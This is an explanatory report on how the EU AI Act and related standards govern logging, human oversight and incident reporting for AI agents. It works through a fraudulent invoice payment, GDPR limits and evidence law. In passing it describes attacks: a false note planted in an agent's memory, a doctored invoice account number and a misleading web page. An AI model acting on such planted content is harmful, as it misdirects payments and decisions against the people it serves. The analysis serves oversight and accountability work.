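The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the main law that requires companies to keep logs of AI systems. Its logging and oversight duties cover only systems classed as high-risk and do not yet apply. Everyone else decides what to record based on voluntary standards, contracts and guesses about what they may later have to prove.

### Which agents the AI Act covers

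The Act does not define an AI agent, but ECIJA's *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026) reports that the Commission considers agents fully covered. The Commission's reasoning is that an agent usually combines a general-purpose model with some form of interface and so meets the definition of an AI system. The Commission describes its thinking on agents as "only preliminary at this stage".

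The duties depend on what the agent is for. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) summarises the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, creditworthiness, life and health insurance, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. A second high-risk group is AI in regulated products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. Paying suppliers is in neither group, so the company in the invoice case would have no high-risk duties. A similar agent that decided which private customers may buy on credit would probably be high-risk.

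The Act divides duties between two roles. The system provider develops the AI system, or has someone develop it, and markets or uses it under its own name. The deployer uses the system in its work. A company that builds a credit agent on a rented model for its own use has both roles, while the firm that serves the model may have neither.

| Article | Who owes the duty | Duty | What it leaves open for agents |
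|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | System provider | Build the system so that it logs events automatically | Which events and which fields |
| 14 | System provider | Design the system so that people can oversee and stop it | Which actions need approval, and what the reviewer must see |
| 19 | System provider | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months | Logs that a model or tool provider holds |
| 26 | Deployer | Assign competent overseers, monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months | The same logs, and how to prove that oversight took place |
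| 73 | System provider | Report serious incidents to the authorities | What a report about an agent should contain |

### What the logging rules leave out

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires logs that help people identify risks and substantial changes, and monitor the system once it is in use. It lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. Those logs must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match, and who verified the result. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the Act prescribes no fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation.

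Suppose the credit agent refuses a customer after reading a web page about someone else with the same name. A log with only the time, the model, the tool names and the refusal would not reveal the mix-up, because it would not contain the page. Whether such a log complies with Article 12 depends on what traceability is "appropriate to the intended purpose", which the article does not define for credit decisions. The article also does not mention hash chains or outside witnesses.

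Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires system providers to keep logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control". The model provider's copy of a prompt is often outside the control of both the system provider and the deployer, and may be deleted after 30 days. Article 25, as amended in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), partly addresses this by requiring a written agreement between the system provider and its suppliers of models, tools and services. The agreement must specify the information and technical access the system provider needs to comply. A system provider could use the agreement to obtain the model provider's record of any edits to the context. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt.

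Six months would be enough for the invoice, since the supplier complained after three weeks. It may be too short for a slow attack, as Pustozerova and colleagues warn. If an attacker plants a false note in an agent's memory in January and the agent acts on it in August, the company may already have lawfully deleted the January log.

### Oversight on paper

Article 14 requires a design that lets overseers understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. It must also let them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. The European Commission's *Article 26* adds that deployers must support overseers and choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

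The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says companies tend to offer an organisation chart as proof. It argues that the real evidence is a named reviewer with authority to decide, a defined trigger for intervening, an escalation route and a record of what happened when the system went wrong.

Even that evidence can mislead. Most of the paid testers in Anthropic's study approved a clearly dangerous command, yet a log of their sessions would show a human decision every time. The Act requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively, so a company would have better evidence if it planted occasional bad requests and recorded how many its reviewers caught.

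### The delay to 2027 and 2028

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has been in force since 27 July 2026. It moves the start of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Legal 500 notes that these fixed dates will not move automatically if technical standards are late. The Omnibus did not change the wording of Articles 12, 14, 19 or 26.

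A high-risk system in use before the relevant date is exempt from the rules unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The exemption could be hard to apply to agents, because a company might swap an agent's model every few months and add tools more often, and it is unclear which of those changes would count as significant.

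Article 73 of the Act, on incident reporting, is outside the part that the Omnibus postponed, so it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the Omnibus did postpone the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so it is hard to see what the reporting duty can cover before December 2027.

### Reporting serious incidents

For the purposes of Article 73, a serious incident is one that leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. An €8,400 payment to a thief would be very unlikely to qualify, but a credit agent illegally refusing people because of their ethnicity would qualify.

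According to Blue Note Logic's *Reporting of serious incidents*, the system provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and generally within 15 days of learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two for the disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider therefore can't wait for a long series of counterfactual re-runs before it reports. Article 73 also forbids the provider from altering the system in a way that could affect a later analysis of the causes, unless it tells the authorities first, so rewriting the agent's instructions soon after an incident could break that rule.

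A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the system provider first, then any importer or distributor and the authorities. If it can't reach the system provider, it takes over the provider's reporting duty. Banks and insurers must also report major computer incidents under the Digital Operational Resilience Act. A&O Shearman explains that, under the Commission's draft guidance, an AI incident in financial services needs an additional AI Act report only if it involves fundamental rights.

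The European Commission published that guidance and a reporting template for comment in September 2025 (*AI Act*, 2025). Digital Policy Alert records a second template, published in November 2025, for providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, who report under Article 55. Neither template is specific to agents. Pustozerova and colleagues would add memory reads and writes, the boundaries across which agents delegated work, and the messages between agents. They also warn that detailed reports could leak confidential data and that attackers may target the reporting system.

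The Article 55 duty is more relevant to the July attack on Hugging Face than Article 73 is. It applied at the time, though the Commission could not fine model providers until 2 August 2026. It is less clear how the duty works for a model that a company runs only internally. Ansari cites an analysis which concludes that the Act covers most internal use of AI systems, but finds that nobody has worked out what this means in practice for a running model.

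Ansari also objects that the Act presumes systemic risk from the computing power used in training, and so ignores abilities that a model gains later from tools and repeated attempts. This is a fair criticism of the compute threshold but not of the whole scheme, because the Commission can also consider autonomy and tool use when it designates a model.

Under the Omnibus, the Commission's AI Office supervises most systems whose model and software come from the same company, and receives their incident reports. The office can enter premises, copy records, demand explanations and order a company to retain data. A company that resists can face daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. The outside investigators who visited OpenAI had no such powers.

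### Standards, and which of them bind anyone

A company that follows a harmonised standard, meaning a European technical standard published in the EU's Official Journal, is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since produced one harmonised standard, on quality management. The others were still in development in October, so companies have no harmonised standard for logging. The ISO/IEC 24970 project, on AI system logging, is meant to fill that gap.

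ISO/IEC TS 8200 covers how to make an AI system controllable from outside, and ISO/IEC 42105 covers human oversight. According to Pustozerova and colleagues, TS 8200 deliberately does not assume that the controller is a person, because people often can't observe or interpret a system's critical internal changes in time. That would fit a policy engine that checks calls to the payment tool better than a clerk who approves them.

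The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked the public in January 2026 how to secure agents. The next month it published a concept paper on agent identity, considering how existing login and authorisation standards could tie an agent's actions to whoever authorised them. Singapore published a governance framework for agentic AI in January 2026, advising companies to limit an agent's tools and data in advance, define the points at which a person must approve its actions, and keep people accountable. AIUC-1, a private standard from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, combines an audit of an agent with access to insurance.

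| Instrument | Binding? | Use in the invoice case |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | None, because paying suppliers is not a high-risk use |
| Harmonised European standards | No, but they give a presumption of compliance | A model for the company's own logs, once the logging standard exists |
| NIST's work on agents | No | Guidance on giving each agent its own identity |
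| Singapore's framework | No | Advice on where to require approval |
| AIUC-1 | Only through a contract | An insurer or customer could demand certification |

For the invoice agent, then, an insurance policy may impose stricter record-keeping than any AI law does.

### Personal data in the records

A full context record of run 5518 contains the name and email address of whoever sent the invoice. If the supplier is a sole trader, the bank account number is personal data too. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need, keep it no longer than necessary, and in many cases erase it on request. The AI Act does not change these rules, and its six-month minimum for keeping logs does not apply where data-protection law provides otherwise.

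The GDPR's right to erasure only partly conflicts with keeping records, because a company can refuse to erase data it needs to meet a legal obligation or to bring or defend a legal claim. So the company can keep the disputed invoice and the record of its payment. It would have more trouble justifying an indefinite archive of every email the agent happened to read.

Replacing the text with a hash does not necessarily remove the problem. In a 2019 joint paper, Spain's data-protection authority and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, explained that hashed data often stays identifiable, for the same reason that a bare hash protects an account number poorly. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, also treats hashed personal data as still personal in its April 2025 draft guidelines on blockchains. It advises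 against putting such data on a blockchain where that would conflict with data-protection principles such as erasure.

In September 2025, however, the EU's Court of Justice held that the same coded data can be personal for one party and not for another, depending on whether each has reasonable means of identifying the person. The case was between the Supervisor and the Single Resolution Board, an EU banking agency. By that reasoning, an audit firm that holds only the latest hash of a long chain probably holds no personal data, while the company that keeps both the hash and the invoice does. Adding a secret random number to each record before hashing it, and destroying the number along with the record, would strengthen the argument.

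Britain's Information Commissioner said in a January 2026 report on agents that organisations remain responsible for how the agents they use handle personal data.

### Who has to prove what

The supplier has delivered the goods but has not been paid. In most legal systems, paying a stranger does not settle a debt, so the company still owes €8,400 unless it can shift the loss to someone else. As a rule, whoever makes a claim has to prove the facts behind it.

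- **Against the supplier:** the company would have to show that the false number was already in the invoice when it left the supplier. The supplier's own signature on the file would be strong evidence, and the mail host's copy somewhat weaker.
- **Against the bank:** EU payment law treats a transfer as correctly executed if the money went to the account number in the order. But since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to compare the payee's name with the account number and warn the payer of a mismatch. The company's claim would be much stronger if it could prove that no warning came. If the bank did send one and the harness ignored it, the harness log becomes evidence against the company.
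- **Against the maker of the agent:** the contract will usually decide. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, counts software as a product. It lets courts presume a defect when a manufacturer fails to disclose evidence as ordered. But it compensates individuals for injury, damaged property and lost data, not businesses for stolen money.

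Defendants are unlikely to avoid liability by blaming an AI agent. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its website chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and held the airline liable for wrong information the chatbot gave about a refund. A California law in force since January 2026 bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

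The company must also get its log admitted as evidence. In American federal courts, a qualified person can certify that an electronic process produces accurate records, or that matching hashes show a copy is identical to the original. The company then doesn't have to call a witness just to authenticate the log. The opponent can still argue that the harness wrote a false record.

The questions are harder when a machine does the analysis, for example if the company offers an AI system's judgment about which step of a run went wrong. A proposed Rule 707 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which a committee of the federal courts released for comment in August 2025, addresses machine-generated evidence offered without an expert witness. It would hold such evidence to the standard for expert testimony, which requires sufficient data and reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. It would exempt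 the output of simple scientific instruments. The comment period ran into February 2026, so under the ordinary procedure the rule could not take effect before December 2027.

AI verdicts on failed runs would have difficulty meeting that standard, given their poor scores on natural failures. A series of counterfactual re-runs with an unchanged control would be more likely to meet it.

### What agent makers disclose

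*When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examines 63 public documents about agents, looking for each step linking a permission to the repair of a mistake. Of the documents, 46 are research papers and the rest are mostly technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks.

| What an outsider could clearly see | Documents out of 63 |
|---|---|
| How the agent's tool use works | 40 |
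| Traces of what the agent did | 37 |
| Where a person or rule can stop an action | 6 |
| Whether an independent party checks the result | 4 |
| How to undo or repair an action | 2 |
| How an affected person can challenge it | 1 |

Shi and DiFranzo chose documents rich in technical detail, so they can't estimate how common each feature is. A company may also have a repair procedure that it never describes in public, and complaints are largely outside the scope of a research paper about a coding agent. Even so, the gap between 37 and 1 is wide, and documents chosen for their detail should have been the most likely to cover the later steps.

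The figure for traces is also weak evidence of their quality, because a default trace can omit the contents of messages. A supplier who reads that an agent "logs all actions" should ask whether the log would include the account number and the email that the number came from.

### Paperwork and surveillance

Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the AI Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the Omnibus made changes "more cosmetic than real". The logging articles support the second point, since the Omnibus left them unchanged. But the duty to log is a weak example of overregulation, because storing a few hundred records a day costs very little. Writing the accompanying documentation takes more work, and the Omnibus did give smaller companies simplified forms for that.

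Shi and DiFranzo's deeper objection is that a good log can become a substitute for accountability. A coding agent may leave a perfect record of a harmful change after the change has taken effect. A customer service agent may follow company policy at every step and leave the customer with nobody to appeal to. In both cases, the record shifts the work of finding the error to people who can no longer prevent it. Without calling for less recording, they want each record to stay connected to the permission behind the action, a point at which someone could have stopped it, an independent check, and a way to repair or contest the result. For the invoice, the company would keep a sealed log that only it can read, and also give the supplier a reference number for the payment and a person to call.

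Surveillance is the harder problem, because more complete records expose more people. Shi and DiFranzo cite research in which keeping records for accountability changed how organisations worked, raised fears of surveillance and met resistance. Ansari notes that monitoring each request to a model affects users' privacy in a way that monitoring its training does not. A log of the invoice agent shows how fast each clerk approves payments, and a manager could use it to rank the clerks. The AI Act requires employers to tell workers before using a high-risk system at work, but that rule would not apply to the invoice agent.

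Encrypting each record separately and letting an outside party control access can reduce the exposure. Clerks also benefit from good records, because without them an innocent clerk who shares a login with agents can't prove they did nothing wrong.
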